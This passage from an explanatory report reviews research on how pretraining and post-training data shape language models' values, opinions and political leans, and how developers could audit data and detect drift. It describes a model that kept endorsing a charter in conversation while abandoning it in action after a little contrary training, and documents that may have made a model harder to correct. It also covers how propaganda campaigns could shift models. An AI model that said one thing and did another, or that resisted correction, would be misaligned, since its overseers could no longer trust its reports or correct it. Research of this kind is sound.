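Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much bigger advantage for early text. They inserted first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an AI assistant reflects on what it has just read in light of a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the corpus. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, giving some models the comments from the start and others the same comments only at the end.

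After identical post-training, the models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values. Those with late comments ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models with no comments. On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less data and 19 points in the larger one. Late comments were still enough to make models resist users' attempts to get around their safety training.

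The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Minder and colleagues tested their models after post-training, which is also when early documents helped in the other study. They also wrote their post-training examples in the voice of the same persona, and the benefit shrank when they used ordinary answers instead. Late insertion is appealing in practice because it costs less. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind the AI documents, explains that the group is moving away from full pretraining runs, partly because of its midtraining results.

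An outside publisher can't choose whether a model trains on its pages early or late, because developers select the text for midtraining. The same thousand pages could therefore have very different effects on two models.

### How far the effect reaches

Training on a narrow kind of text can change a model quite broadly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but rarely named it. The models then chose answers that fit the belief 14 to 24 points more often on kinds of question they had not trained on. On factual questions that they had previously got right, models trained to react as if incapable were three to six times as likely to answer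 "I don't know" as those trained on the opposite belief.

The reactions had the largest effect when they were written as the model's own replies. In one model, presenting them as another person's thoughts reduced the shift from 22 points to 16.5, and presenting them as examples on a worksheet halved it. Web pages are closer to these two weaker formats. Mixing in reactions from a second belief also weakened the effect, which suggests that a varied corpus offers some protection.

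The effects of the documents about AI generalized less well in a stronger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 of the positive or negative documents. The researchers then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, but left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effects.

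On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic chats, models trained on positive documents and models trained on negative ones mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On one chat test, the negative documents produced better behaviour than the positive ones. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, their behaviour did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. The documents may also have made the models better at detecting that they were being tested, but the researchers did not check this.

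In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show that a small amount of contrary training can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

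The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that put profit first and repeated the fine-tuning. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A questionnaire would not have detected the change. A value that a model picked up from millions of words of web text may be just as easy to override with a few examples of what to do.

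### Three thousand documents on animal welfare

Animal welfare is a useful second case because developers give it little attention in post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a test by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI models to care more about animals. Brazilek also worked on the study of Wikipedia edits described at the start.

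The group used another model to write about 3,000 policy memos, research abstracts, news stories and similar documents. These presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions show and that leads to better results, but none told the reader to care about animals. Many also described helpful, honest AI systems as naturally developing empathy for animals. The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. An AI judge scored both copies' answers to 26 questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes out of a park.

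| Further training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In the first row, the model trained on 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The documents were much longer, and the model learned from every word of them, while in the other set it learned only from the answers. The row is therefore not a fair comparison of the two formats, because the documents' advantage might come mostly from having 27 times as much text.

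By the last row, documents no longer have an advantage over questions and answers. The paper's abstract reports this, but its list of contributions includes the claim that the gains in compassion survive later fine-tuning. Both can be true because they rest on different comparisons. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a control model on documents about urban density, another cause associated with the political left. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%, so training on the animal documents still made a difference of about 11 points.

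The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the documents are more robust to later training than the questions and answers. The model trained on documents lost 25 points, while the model trained on questions and answers gained 11, probably because the unrelated examples made it better at answering questions in general.

Five thousand examples is also very little post-training. Tice and colleagues used more than 400 times as many conversations, and their effect lasted. When they trained the finished models on another 1.86 million exchanges about code and multiple-choice questions, the misalignment rates barely changed. They trained a base model on their AI documents before any assistant training, while the animal documents in this comparison were used to train a finished assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this order explains the difference. The amount of text could also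 explain it, since the AI documents ran to billions of tokens.

### How many pages make one per cent

The 14.9 million AI documents contained about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 each. If the 40,000 Pravda network pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl had the same average length, they would contain about 30 million tokens. The comparison gives a sense of how much text a 1% share requires.

| Training stage | Tokens in 1% | Documents of 740 tokens | Collections the size of Pravda's |
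|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining of the 6.9-billion-parameter models | 500 million | 680,000 | 17 |
| Pretraining of the same models | 5 billion | 6.8 million | 170 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 1 billion | 1.4 million | 34 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 59 billion | 80 million | 2,000 |

At its projected rate, the Pravda network would take about 22 years to publish 80 million documents, and filters and deduplication would remove most of them from the corpus. Documents as long as the ones OpenAI used, which averaged nearly 1,500 tokens, would halve the number needed. No single campaign described so far comes near 1% of a modern pretraining corpus. That would take a whole genre of writing, such as everything people have published about AI.

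The team chose the 1% share and did not test a smaller one in pretraining. Less might have been enough, because the models usually reached their final misalignment rates fairly early in midtraining.

A campaign with a narrower aim might also need far less data. The team spread its documents over 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 positive documents for each. Pravda has 14 times as many pages in the archive as any one question had positive documents, and those documents contained only about 2 million tokens, or 0.0004% of the pretraining corpus. We can't conclude that 2,800 documents are enough to change one answer. The effect reached even questions that had no documents, so documents for the other questions presumably helped. But changing a model's view of one war is a much smaller task than changing how it behaves as an AI.

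The animal documents are at the low end of the scale, since their 5.12 million tokens would be 0.001% of a 500-billion-token corpus. Like the Wikipedia edits, they made up all of the extra training text, and nobody has tested them as such a small share of a corpus.

### The ethics of well-meant nudging

People who want to add such documents have a reasonable case. No corpus is neutral, because a model will learn something about AI and animals whatever anyone does. If nobody intervenes, it learns from whoever happened to publish the most, and animals can't publish anything. The filtering experiment suggests that this default can be bad, since ordinary writing about AI led a model to make worse choices. Adding documents also reduced ability fairly little, by an average of 2 to 4 points across seven benchmarks.

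Some developers already openly shape values this way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, trained models on synthetic documents about their "model spec", the text that sets out how a model should behave. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values if the documents discussed different specs.

But every group can make the same case. Brad Parscale thought he was correcting a bias against Israel. Chinese officials could say that scripted news corrects the hostility of the foreign press. A meat producers' association could take the template for the animal documents, change the topic to farmers' livelihoods and generate 3,000 memos in a day. Both research groups acknowledge that others could use the method to instil bad values. If good intentions are enough to justify it, everyone can justify using it, and models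 will end up with the values of whoever can generate the most text.

Persuasive writing that a crawler might find should be judged by whether it would be acceptable if only people read it. The volunteers' Wikipedia edits pass this test because they cited sources and any other editor could remove them. A stricter rule against all persuasive writing that a crawler might find would prohibit most advocacy.

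Many of the animal documents contain invented evidence. The model that wrote them was told to include "realistic statistics", and it made some up. One memo credits the University of California, Berkeley, with showing that well-trained AI systems develop empathy for animals, and cites a review of 120 studies by the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, which gives anyone using the method a reason to invent more of these claims. A model that learns to care about animals from such documents may also learn false claims about real institutions.

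Who adds the text also matters. A developer can record what it added, test for side effects and retrain if something goes wrong. An outside group can do none of this once its pages are in a crawl, and side effects are likely enough to worry about. The model trained on animal documents also showed more compassion towards people, but it gave less practical advice than the control and seemed to defer less to people. The researchers think the documents may have made the model harder to correct, although a standard benchmark found no such change.

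The group published its documents and describes them as a demonstration for AI companies, which it hopes will write better ones. It also calls for developers to disclose what they add to pretraining data and to involve many parties in deciding which values to encode. Disclosure would let outsiders object, but someone would still have to choose the values. A developer that accepts documents from an animal welfare group but rejects them from meat producers needs a better reason than that the first group's values are good, because both groups would say that about their own.

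## What post-training does to an imbalance of opinion

Post-training may not remove the opinions a model picked up from the web, even though it comes last and developers choose its data more carefully than they choose web pages. The models trained on documents about well-behaved AI kept much of the effect through post-training. To even out an imbalance of opinion, post-training would need data that is balanced on the question and a training method that can undo what the model has already learned.

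### Majorities grow during training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens when post-training data contain more of one group's opinions than another's. From Pew Research Center surveys, they used multiple-choice questions to which two groups of Americans favoured different answers. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They found 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans. They reworded 100 of these in 25 ways each to make 2,500 training examples, and kept the other 100 for testing. Across eleven versions of the training set, the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

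They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with combinations of three methods. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that earn a higher reward. All five training paths began with supervised training. One ended there, and the other four continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. On the longer paths, only the last stage used an uneven mix.

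The agreement score measures which group a model sides with:

Agr(p) = n1 / (n1 + n2)

Here p is the first group's share of the training examples, and n1 and n2 count the test questions on which the model picks the first or second group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means the model picks the two groups' answers equally often. Amplification means the score is further from 0.5 than p is, on the same side.

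Suppose 60% of the training answers are the Democrats'. On 100 test questions, the model picks the Democrats' answer 72 times, the Republicans' 24 times and some other option 4 times. Leaving out the other 4, its score is 72/96 = 0.75, an amplification of 15 points over the 60% in the training data. The real results were similar. After supervised training on a 60% Democratic mix, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72, and on a 40% mix it scored 0.26.

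The table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups:

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | +15 points | −5 points |
| Supervised, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

These averages could not exceed 25 points, because a model trained on a 90% majority can exaggerate it by at most 10 points. On covered questions, every path exaggerated the majority on average, and only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and groups understated it. On the other questions, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less than the training mix would suggest. Their scores changed mainly while the first group's share was between 30% and 70%, then levelled off.

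Part of the exaggeration comes from counting only a model's most likely answer. By that measure, a model that gave one answer a 60% probability on every question would choose it every time. Chatbot users mostly see this exaggerated version. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification shrank on all five paths, most for supervised training, but it did not disappear overall.

In a second set of experiments, the models learned to write a short argument before choosing, which reduced the exaggeration. Their scores stayed close to the proportions in the training data, so a 60% majority did not grow much, but the models still sided with whichever group had supplied more of the examples.

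Mixing the 2,500 opinion examples with up to 12,500 unrelated general-knowledge questions barely reduced the models' exaggeration of the majority opinion. Adding more questions than opinion examples brought no consistent further reduction. This fits the idea that an opinion's influence depends on its share of the text on its own topic, but the experiment diluted the opinions only sixfold, far less than a web corpus would.

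The experiment has a serious weakness. When the team listed the answer options in reverse order, the relation between the training mix and the agreement score usually reversed too. The models had evidently learned largely which option number to pick. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to the order, so this is partly a general problem with multiple-choice tests. But it means the scores are better evidence of how training magnifies a majority than of what the models would say about immigration in a conversation.

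### Why preference training keeps an earlier lean

The team tested whether later training can remove a political lean, using eleven versions of Llama whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised training brought all eleven back to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left their scores close to where they had started.

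The mathematics of the two methods explains much of this difference. Take a question with two answers, A and B, and let the odds be the probability of A divided by the probability of B. If training ran until it could improve no further, and a share p of the examples favoured A, the results would be:

- supervised training: new odds = p/(1 − p)
- DPO: new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The old odds do not appear in the supervised formula, so the starting opinion makes no difference. In DPO, training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before that stage, and the preference pairs only say how far to move from there. If the pairs are balanced, p/(1 − p) equals 1 and the odds stay the same. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. That gives these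 probabilities of answer A:

| Examples favouring A | Supervised training | DPO, starting at 50% | DPO, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 37% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Real training stops well short of these limits, but the formulas explain why DPO can greatly exaggerate a small majority when the model starts out undecided, yet can also preserve a lean that balanced data ought to remove. In the experiment, a version of Llama trained only on Republican answers needed about 70% Democratic pairs in DPO to become neutral.

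GRPO can fail for a different reason. The model writes eight answers to a question, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If all eight answers are the same, no reward differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The version trained only on Republican answers still sided with Republicans after GRPO had rewarded only Democratic ones.

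Training with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated majorities least, but it was also the worst at removing an earlier lean. Each model had eleven starting versions, and on this path four of Llama's, five of Qwen's and eight of Olmo's never reached an even split, whatever the final mix. A method that seems safe because it adds little bias may just not be changing the model much.

Some of the advantage of supervised training may come from its learning rate, which was 40 times higher than in the other two methods, so each example could change the model much more. Developers commonly use different rates for different methods, as the team did here, but the experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain at equal rates.

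### Leans that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a smaller model on answers written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller "student" models on those answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, yet the students ended up leaning towards their teachers' sides.

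The effect was small. On covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average, while their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. The students may have picked up part of the lean through a habit of choosing certain option numbers, but they also picked it up from mathematics solutions written in ordinary text.

It is unclear whether this would happen in a developer's own training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect, in which a model picks up another model's preference for cats from lists of numbers. The effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) and vanished when they trained all the weights. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train their student models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports weaker transfer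 between different models than within one family. Liu and colleagues' results don't fit that pattern neatly, since the largest gap was in an Olmo student, which is unrelated to the Llama teachers.

### Which stage sets a stance

In all these experiments, the imbalance was in the post-training data. Nobody varied the opinions in the pretraining corpus and then tracked them through the same five paths, so applying the results to an imbalance on the web is an inference. That inference is weaker if supervised training overwrites a model's opinions, and there is some evidence that it does.

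In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Supervised training changed the stances quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, its supportive answers rose by 15 points and its neutral answers hardly increased. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a position on immigration.

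Preference training on two popular datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which fits most of their results, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the stability to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but express much the same values.

To check this, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now had a large effect. On immigration, where the model already leaned towards support, pairs favouring support raised its support by 53 points, while pairs favouring opposition only partly shifted it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, barely changed the model's stance in either direction. Like Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests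 that preference training tends to strengthen or keep a model's existing stance.

A model may keep an earlier opinion even if it gives more neutral answers. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT, which often declines to take sides, so a model trained on them may learn to avoid giving an opinion when someone asks for one. It could still choose facts that favor one side when writing a school essay, and a test that counts only supporting, neutral and opposing answers could miss that.

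### Can a lean from pretraining get through?

The study that found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's pretraining mix also examined the model's post-training data. Political text made up about 2.5% of post-training documents, compared with 5.4% in pretraining, but it was more lopsided. Among documents with a political leaning, about 86% in the supervised data and 82% in the preference data were left-leaning, compared with 64% in the pretraining mix. A developer who relied on this post-training to balance the web's politics would be adding mostly left-leaning text to a mix that already leaned left.

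The researchers also measured whether more documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration, and compared the results with the model's answers to the voting-advice questionnaire. The correlation was 0.92 between Olmo 3's pretraining data and its base model, and 0.96 between its supervised data and the model after supervised training. The models' stances leaned in the same direction at every stage.

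These correlations are high, but each rests on only eight issues. The stances in the different pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. Olmo's answers would therefore match a corpus it had never been trained on almost as well as its own. The results fit the idea that pretraining set the direction and post-training kept it, but they can't show that this happened, because nearly every dataset leaned the same way.

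A lean can also enter post-training through the reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to write better ones. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to give relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The difference was already present in the pretrained models.

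The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical human preference data. On one dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In the team's tests, offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, but that did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. This is the most direct evidence that a pretraining lean can influence the scores meant to correct it. It doesn't show that web text caused the lean, since Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their data.

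In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) controlled the pretraining data. They pretrained small models on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with its own format, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The models soon wrote almost all their solutions in one format. One model began reinforcement learning with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, and converged on the second, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model began with a similar split but converged on the first format and ended up less accurate.

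So a change in the pretraining mix had little visible effect before post-training but decided the outcome afterwards. If opinions behaved the same way, a test of the base model could miss a small influence that post-training would later amplify. But solution formats are only an analogy for opinions, and models don't always converge on a single format. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that kept several strategies from pretraining and learned to use different ones for different types of problem. A model might likewise keep several political viewpoints and express different ones depending on who seems to be asking.

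### Which nudges would survive

Post-training is most likely to overwrite a nudge on a subject that its supervised examples cover directly. Developers have good reason to write such examples for elections, abortion and other well-known controversies, so a slant in how a model answers "Which party should I vote for?" may not last. A nudge on an obscure subject, such as Sean McCann's plan for affordable housing or the causes of a battle in a small village, has the best chance of surviving unchanged, because developers are much less likely to have written examples about it. Preference data would rarely correct the nudge either, because even when a pair of answers mentions the subject, both probably take the same view.

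Post-training could amplify nudges that agree with a lean in its data. In Olmo 3's case, that would favour left-leaning text over right-leaning text, even if equal amounts of both reached the pretraining corpus. The size of the effect would also depend on how evenly the model was divided initially. For Llama after supervised training, increasing the share of Democratic examples from 40% to 60% raised the agreement score by 46 points, or 2.3 points per percentage point. From 60% to 100%, each percentage point added only about 0.7. If pretraining nudges work in the same way, a small shared push would matter most on questions where the existing text is almost evenly split. The same push for a view expressed in 10% of the text might not change the model's usual answer.

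## How developers could detect and limit a cumulative shift

A model can drift without any single page, publisher or release looking suspicious, so a developer has to compare totals over a long period. The developer can detect a change in the training corpus before paying for a training run, then check the trained model's answers to see whether the change mattered.

### Counting what the corpus contains

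Developers could audit successive crawls by recording how much text comes from each source, how much repeats text from elsewhere, and which side the text favors on each topic in each language.

Counting sources is the easiest part, and it can reveal changes nobody planned. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked which websites tell AI crawlers to stay away. Among news outlets, 58% of politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning ones. Sites with strongly partisan audiences supplied 27.7% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025, though these figures presumably cover only sites whose audiences the researchers could score. Blocking would tend to raise the partisan share, but the researchers don't claim that it caused the increase.

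The result depends on the definition of a partisan site and on the dates compared. Here, a partisan site is one that voters of one party shared on Twitter roughly three times as often as voters of the other. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group include "grants" with "NIH" (the US medical research agency) and "student" with "Yale", so the group evidently includes more than campaigners. The partisan share grew by 12% between 2020 and 2025, but comparing the periods before and after 2023 gives growth of 55% for left-leaning sites and 44% for right-leaning ones. A developer who wants comparable results has to fix the list of sites and the dates beforehand.

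A developer should measure copied messages both before and after deduplication. The number of sites that carry a message beforehand shows how far it has spread, and the amount of text left afterwards shows how much of it the model will learn from. Partial copies survive deduplication, so the developer has to search for shared passages, as Waight and colleagues did with five-word sequences. The developer should also weight text by how often it will be used in training. TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, was trained on data that repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. This increased its Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion and gave any slant in that text correspondingly more weight.

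Stance is the hardest thing to count, and a total across topics can be misleading. If a corpus contains 900 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents on one topic, and the reverse on another, the total is even. Ceron and colleagues published counts by policy issue for several datasets. The table gives the number of left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in RefinedWeb, a web corpus used for pretraining, and in the supervised post-training data of Olmo 2.

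| Subject | RefinedWeb | Olmo 2 supervised data |
|---|---|---|
| All political documents | 2.3 | 11.8 |
| Environmental protection | 3.9 | 34 |
| Civil rights and minority protections | 3.2 | 34 |
| Law and order | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Limits on migration | 1.2 | 5.1 |

In the supervised data, 304 documents supported more environmental protection and 9 opposed it. A developer who knew only the overall ratio would underestimate the imbalance on the environment and overestimate it on policing.

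Random samples also miss subjects that few documents discuss, and these are the easiest for a campaign to dominate. Ceron and colleagues sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix. If 10,000 of the mix's 3.15 billion web documents discussed one local election, such a sample would include only one or two of them. Classifying every document is possible but slow. The classifier handled about 100,000 documents a day on one graphics processor, so the whole mix would take a thousand processors about a month. Developers could work faster by choosing sensitive subjects in advance and searching for them by keyword.

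The classifier also makes mistakes. On a test set of news articles, it recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. A constant error has little effect on comparisons over time, but a developer who switches to a better classifier has to run it on the old crawls too, or the improvement will look like drift.

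### TildeOpen and the case against filters

A developer who finds propaganda in a corpus can remove it, as the Latvian company Tilde did for TildeOpen. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with falsehoods, which then reach the systems that train on it. The team first removed websites on blocklists such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

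The blocklist is fairly easy to defend, because it targets particular publishers for a stated reason and anyone can check the names. Deleting whole topics is harder to defend, because vocabulary shows what a document is about but not which side it takes. Exiled Russian journalists write about the war too, and gay Russians write about their own lives, so the filter probably removed some of their work along with the propaganda.

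Deleting a topic may not improve the balance of views on it. Suppose a Russian corpus has 8,000 pages that repeat the Kremlin's account of the war and 2,000 that dispute it. A topic filter that catches 95% of both leaves 400 and 100, which is still four to one. A blocklist that catches half of the Kremlin's pages and none of the others leaves 4,000 and 2,000, or two to one. The topic filter does leave less Russian text on the war, so the model will rely more on Ukrainian, Polish and English pages. Tilde may well consider that an improvement, and many people would agree, but deleting the topic is still a choice about whose account the model learns.

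Leaving the text in is also a choice, so this objection isn't a reason to avoid filtering altogether. It is a good argument for publishing what a filter removes, which Tilde partly did by naming the topics, and for testing the filter's effect. The paper's benchmarks cover grammar, reading and general knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter changed the model's output about Ukraine.

Developers can also give sources more or less weight in training without deleting anything. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how often training draws on different kinds of sites, to make up for those that block crawlers. A developer could also cap the combined weight of all pages that share a passage, which would limit a syndicate's influence without removing its pages. Both methods require someone to choose a target. Ceron and colleagues doubt that political neutrality is achievable and argue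 that developers should document the composition of their data so that others can judge it.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

Counting shows what is in the corpus, but not which documents affected an answer. Influence functions estimate this. They approximate what would happen to an answer if the developer removed one document and retrained the model, without actually retraining it. For a document z and an answer q, the estimate is

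influence of z on q ≈ g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) describes how training on the document pushes each of the model's weights, and g(q) describes which changes to the weights would make the answer more likely. If the two point the same way, training on the document makes the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the model's overall error rises as the weights move in different directions, and its inverse (H⁻¹) gives more importance to directions in which the error rises slowly.

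For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used one to trace answers from models of four sizes back to training text. For a maths problem about selling clips, a highly ranked passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator cable. A highly ranked passage for the largest model explained how to count friends in a network, which involves similar reasoning. In larger models, English passages that influenced an English answer also had more influence on its Korean and Turkish translations. A developer who finds a slant in Turkish answers may therefore have to look for its source in English text.

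Drift is hard to trace by ranking individual passages because, as Anthropic found, influence is concentrated in a small fraction of the training data but still spread across many passages. Suppose the 100 most influential passages each move an answer by 0.01 points, while a campaign's 10,000 pages each move it by 0.001 points. The top 100 passages account for 1 point and the campaign for 10, but a list of the top 100 contains none of the campaign's pages. The developer would have to add up the scores for a whole group of pages, and that sum would ignore interactions between the pages.

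The scores may also be wrong. *Under the Influence* checked them by retraining small models without the relevant text. For facts such as the capital of France, it examined the ten highest-scoring sentences, at most 35% of which mentioned both the country and the city. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds mentioned only one of them. The others may still have mattered, since a model can learn from indirect evidence. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows in larger models.

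*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting data. Different attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. For example, a government could do this to blame a rival for a model's answers. Developers can use influence scores to choose which documents to investigate, but they shouldn't treat the scores as proof that those documents caused the model's answers.

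### Asking every release the same questions

Drift in the training data matters only if it changes the model's answers. Developers can test for this by asking every release the same set of questions, in several languages and with web search turned off. Each language should have its own baseline, because comparing two languages with each other would miss a slant that grows in both.

The best public template for such a test is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), conducted during the 2024 US election. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. They put these to 12 models almost daily from July to November, which cost about $33,000 on top of free credits from some companies. The design is still useful, although the models are long out of date.

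The control questions are its most valuable feature. Answers to 158 questions, such as those about how American elections work or how a candidate voted before 2024, should not have depended on the campaign, so any change in them probably came from a change to the model. The other 415 questions concerned the campaign itself, so news could affect the answers of models with web search. A further 32 questions on subjects such as maths and medicine had nothing to do with elections, and could show whether a change affected the whole system.

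The abrupt shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October was easy to explain, because OpenAI moved users to a new version that day. But several Claude and GPT models shifted together on 3 September, and Cen and colleagues could not find the cause. It would be odd for two rival companies to change their models on the same day, so the cause may have been the researchers' own setup. They switched to a new version of Perplexity's search model on that date. Anyone who runs such a test for years needs to keep the software, settings and scoring method fixed, as well as the questions.

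Cen and colleagues compared each answer with the average answer to the same question over the whole period. This works well for finding sudden jumps, but steady drift moves the average too. The comparison also measures how different an answer is, but not which way it leans. A drift test needs a fixed reference and a directional score, such as the share of answers that favour one side.

Developers should also keep at least some of the questions private, because a model trained on published questions may learn the expected answers. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions and their answers to a model's pretraining data, four copies of each raised its score by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

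### Checks between training stages

A developer can narrow down where a change began by asking the model the same questions after each stage of training. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3 because its developers released the model as it stood after every stage. Researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter version 43,960 questions at five points, from the end of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. Each question involved a choice between two values, such as sexual freedom and age-appropriateness, and the researchers used the answers to rank 265 values at each point.

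The ranking moved towards caution when the model learned from example conversations, then moved back when it learned from preference comparisons. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking little, probably because it rewarded only answers that software could check. Testing only the finished model would have missed most of the movement, because the two largest changes partly cancelled out.

The study also found that many of the values rose or fell together, depending on how often a model refused requests. An increase in refusals can therefore look like a change in a model's values on dozens of subjects at once. Developers should record refusals separately and include plenty of questions that no model has reason to refuse.

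Base models are harder to test because they often continue a question instead of answering it. Ceron and colleagues found weaker and less consistent stances in base models, and one gave so many invalid answers that its stances had no significant correlation with its data. Developers can avoid some of this by comparing the probabilities a base model gives to two possible answers. But a base model that looks unchanged may still behave differently after post-training, as happened in the earlier experiment with formats for maths solutions.

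### A fixed baseline and a 3-point alarm

Suppose a developer measures how often a model sides with one view and sets an alarm for any change above 3 points. Each of ten releases moves 1.5 points in the same direction.

| Release | Change from the previous release | Change from the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 4.5 points (alarm) |
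| 10 | 1.5 points | 15.0 points |

Comparing each release with the previous one never triggers the alarm, even though the model ends up 15 points from where it began. Comparing each release with the fixed baseline triggers it at the third release, because the second is exactly 3 points from the baseline and the alarm requires a shift of more than 3.

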